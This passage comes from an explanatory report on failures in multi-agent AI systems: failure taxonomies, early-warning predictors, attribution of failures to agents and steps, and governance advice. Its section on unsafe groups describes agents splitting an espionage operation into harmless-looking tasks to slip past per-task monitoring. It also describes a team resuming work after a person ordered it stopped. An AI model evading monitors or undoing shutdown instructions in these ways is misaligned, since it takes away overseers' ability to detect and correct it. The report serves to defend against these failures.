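Cemri and colleagues found faulty checking in successful runs as well as failed ones. They found agents failing to recognise when to stop only in failed runs, but the percentages correspond to about 4 of 38 failed runs and none of 22 successful ones, so the difference could easily be chance. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found that incorrect checking separated failed from successful runs most clearly. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of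 that gap is nearly true by definition, because a wrong answer that passes a check counts as incorrect checking.

### Whether better models would be enough

Cemri and colleagues tried repairing two of the systems without changing the model.

| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2, mathematics, GPT-4o | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| AG2, mathematics, GPT-4 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
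| ChatDev, short functions (HumanEval) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |

In AG2, the new structure had one agent solve the problem, another write code for it, and a third check both and decide when to stop. In ChatDev, work was revised until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds. The largest gain, 15.6 points, was five more programs out of 32. On HumanEval, the new structure solved about three more of the 164 problems. Its gain in AG2 with GPT-4 wasn't statistically significant.

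From these results and the logs, Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't remove all the failures in MAST, because many come from the way a system is organised. The repairs kept the model the same, so they show that design matters but not what a better model would do with the same design. The researchers came closer to testing this in another part of the study, where they ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on a weak model and a stronger one, with 100 runs for each combination.

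| | CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev: labelled failures per run | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| ChatDev: runs with repeated steps | 97% | 96% |
| ChatDev: runs that didn't recognise when to stop | 97% | 94% |
| MetaGPT: labelled failures per run | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| MetaGPT: runs with repeated steps | 99% | 35% |
| MetaGPT: runs that didn't recognise when to stop | 76% | 3% |

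With the stronger model, both systems had 63% fewer labelled failures, a far bigger improvement than any of the repairs achieved on AG2 or HumanEval. Yet ChatDev's agents still repeated steps in nearly every run, while the same change of model mostly eliminated the repetition in MetaGPT. This supports a weaker version of the conjecture, that a bad structure can keep a better model from helping with particular faults.

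The failure shares in MAST are a poor forecast for a new system built on the models of late 2026. Most of the logs come from GPT-4o and other models that are now far behind, and newer models have improved at some of the skills involved, such as pooling facts that different agents hold. The list of failure modes is still a useful checklist, and labelling a log with o1 cost Cemri and colleagues about $1.80 on average. After a change of model, a designer can label a sample of new logs and see which faults remain.

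### Warning signs during a discussion

MAST labels a run after it ends. Pitre and colleagues, whose taxonomy of communication failures appeared in October 2026, also tried to predict failures while agents were still talking. They built the taxonomy from 3,211 multi-round debates that ended in a wrong answer. It has six broad groups: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. To test its coverage, they asked people who had not seen the taxonomy to describe what went wrong in 200 failed debates. The taxonomy had a specific label for 93.4% of the errors these people described.

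Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, and failures of consensus in 83.4%. In a sample of 500 successful debates, 91.2% also had at least one error. Mistakes in reasoning appeared in 35% of both groups. The biggest difference was in sticking with a wrong interpretation of the question, which occurred in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Some of the difference is probably because the model that labelled the failed debates had access to the outcome, while the one that labelled the successful debates did not.

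Being able to look things up helped groups recover from wrong answers. On medical questions, where agents could search textbooks, discussion overturned about 61% of the majorities that were wrong after the first round, compared with 11% on ethical questions.

To give early warning of failures, Pitre and colleagues trained a small statistical model on 304 debates. After each round, the model predicts whether a particular failure will begin in the next one. It uses only things a program can count, such as how evenly the answers are split, who has changed sides, and how confident the agents say they are, and not the text of the debate.

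| Failure predicted | Share of cases caught in time | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing too early | 69% | 60% |
| Never resolving a disagreement | 70% | 52% |
| Never recovering after an agent answers "unknown" | 74% | 88% |

In 100 such debates, about 44 would involve premature agreement. The model would catch 30 of them and raise about 20 false alarms. That many false alarms is acceptable if a warning only triggers a check of the source, but not if it stops the debate. For the last failure in the table, a simple rule that warns whenever an agent answers "unknown" does nearly as well as the model. The rule caught 92% of cases, and 74% of its warnings were right.

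Nobody has yet shown that acting on these warnings produces more correct answers. The debates also used open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters, and none was a long job in which agents work mainly through shared files. A team of agents that writes software needs other signals, such as a file that keeps returning to an earlier version.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

When a conclusion is wrong, the fault may lie hundreds of steps earlier. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the search for it an exact definition. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. The mistake is a decisive error if

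$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0.$$

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Three experts applied the definition to Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They spent 84 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. Annotators seem to agree less on longer logs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), their agreement on the critical step (measured by kappa) was 0.91 for logs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 for coding logs averaging 120.

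Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the errors. Showing GPT-4o the whole log at once was the best way to identify the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Showing the log one step at a time was best for finding the exact step, but the model was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero.

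*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the best method published by October 2026, did considerably better, identifying the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the exact step in 52.7%. The method first links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects, and asks a model which correction would have saved the run. In one example, a web-searching agent fetched a table of films at step 12, an assistant compared two rankings at step 16, and the team gave a wrong count at step 19. The cause was step 16, because the table was right but the assistant left out a film when comparing the rankings.

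Most of the improvement in finding the exact step came from the method. When Deng and colleagues gave the same new model the whole log and simply asked it to identify the step, it was right only 17.9% of the time.

Deng and colleagues report 85.4% for the agent and 80.3% for the step on Who&When Pro, the collection of planted errors. Those figures are less trustworthy, because *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in two of the collection's agent systems, a simple program reading one step at a time could pick out the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of the two, the faulty step was almost always the last one with any recorded reasoning. A method can therefore score well there without working out how an error spread.

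A diagnosis with about 50% accuracy on real failures only suggests where to look first. The designer can confirm it by replaying the run, but one successful replay isn't enough, because agents don't behave identically each time. If the team succeeds in 60% of replays without any correction, one success after the correction is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. The designer should restart the run from the suspect step several times with the correction and several times without it, and compare the success rates.

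Diagnoses are more useful in aggregate than individually. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods, though often wrong about single failures, correctly identified which agent in one system caused the most failures. This works only if the method's wrong diagnoses don't all name the same agent, so a person should check a few diagnoses in each batch.

Attributing a failure to one agent can also suggest the wrong repair. If a reader agent records 21 minutes instead of 12 and the error goes uncaught, the definition attributes the failure to the reader, while MAST would classify it as a checking failure. Rewriting the reader's instructions might prevent that mistake, but a better check would also catch others like it.

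Some failures, such as a market crash to which many agents contributed, have no single decisive step. To trace these, Tang and colleagues replay a simulated run many times, replacing different sets of actions with safe ones, then give each action a share of the blame equal to its average effect. In their simulated economies, most of the risk had usually built up long before the crisis, while in their simulated financial markets and social networks it mostly appeared just before. With four agents and five steps, their standard setting needs on the order of 20,000 replays, so the method is better suited to simulations that take little compute than to teams of agents doing real work.

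### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

All of these tests cover the whole group because agents that are safe individually aren't reliably safe together. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's August 2026 analysis, Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude for espionage. One agent split the operation into tasks that looked harmless, and other agents carried them out, so monitoring that judged each task separately failed. Anderson also cites work by Shen and colleagues, in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. A monitor should therefore be able to read all of a team's logs together.

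The same problem affects people's ability to correct a system. An agent is corrigible if it lets people change its instructions or shut it down. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents may not be corrigible even when each agent in it is.

The sleeping-pill team could run into a simple version of this. Suppose a person tells agent 7 to stop work on paper 31 because the journal has withdrawn it. Agent 7 obeys. Its claim on the paper later expires, because claims are designed to expire in case an agent crashes, and agent 9 takes the paper over. The team has undone the instruction even though no agent resisted it. The person needs to stop the task as well as the agent, by marking the paper "withdrawn" in the shared record. To test this, the designer can give such an order mid-run and check an hour later whether any agent has resumed the work.

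Other kinds of machinery have a similar problem. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can come from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed, so checking the components can't replace checking the system.

### What deploying organisations should do

How much of a system an organisation can test depends on who controls the agents. That is the central idea of a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a sequel to their earlier guide. It distinguishes three situations:

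- *singular governance*, in which one organisation controls every agent, as with the sleeping-pill team;
- *federated governance*, in which several organisations' agents work under agreed rules, as they would if the team bought papers from a publisher's sales agent;
- *open environments*, in which agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole, as they would if the team dealt with unknown agents on the web.

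Reid and colleagues advise an organisation to identify which of these situations applies to each of its systems and which controls suit the risks there. It should then decide whether to deploy the system, keep governing it afterwards, and recognise the limits of its control. This guidance creates no legal duties. They also warn that controls which work inside one organisation don't automatically carry over to the other two situations.

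A company can't run all of these tests on a system that includes another organisation's agents. It can remove its own checker or plant an error in its own reader's work, but it can't do either to a publisher's agent or read that agent's context. The two organisations would have to agree in advance on joint tests and on which logs each will hand over after a failure. MAST also fits such systems less well. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), several of its failure modes, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, presuppose a shared process. Other failures occur instead, such as never discovering that another organisation's agent has a needed skill.

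Developers' own evaluations do little to fill this gap. As of August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent testing in system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe their tests of a new model: some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, the simulation of competing businesses. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *ORBIT* that existing safety benchmarks mostly test a single agent or one threat at a time. Good results in a system card are therefore weak evidence about a team built from that model, so the organisation has to test the team itself and retest it whenever the provider changes the model.
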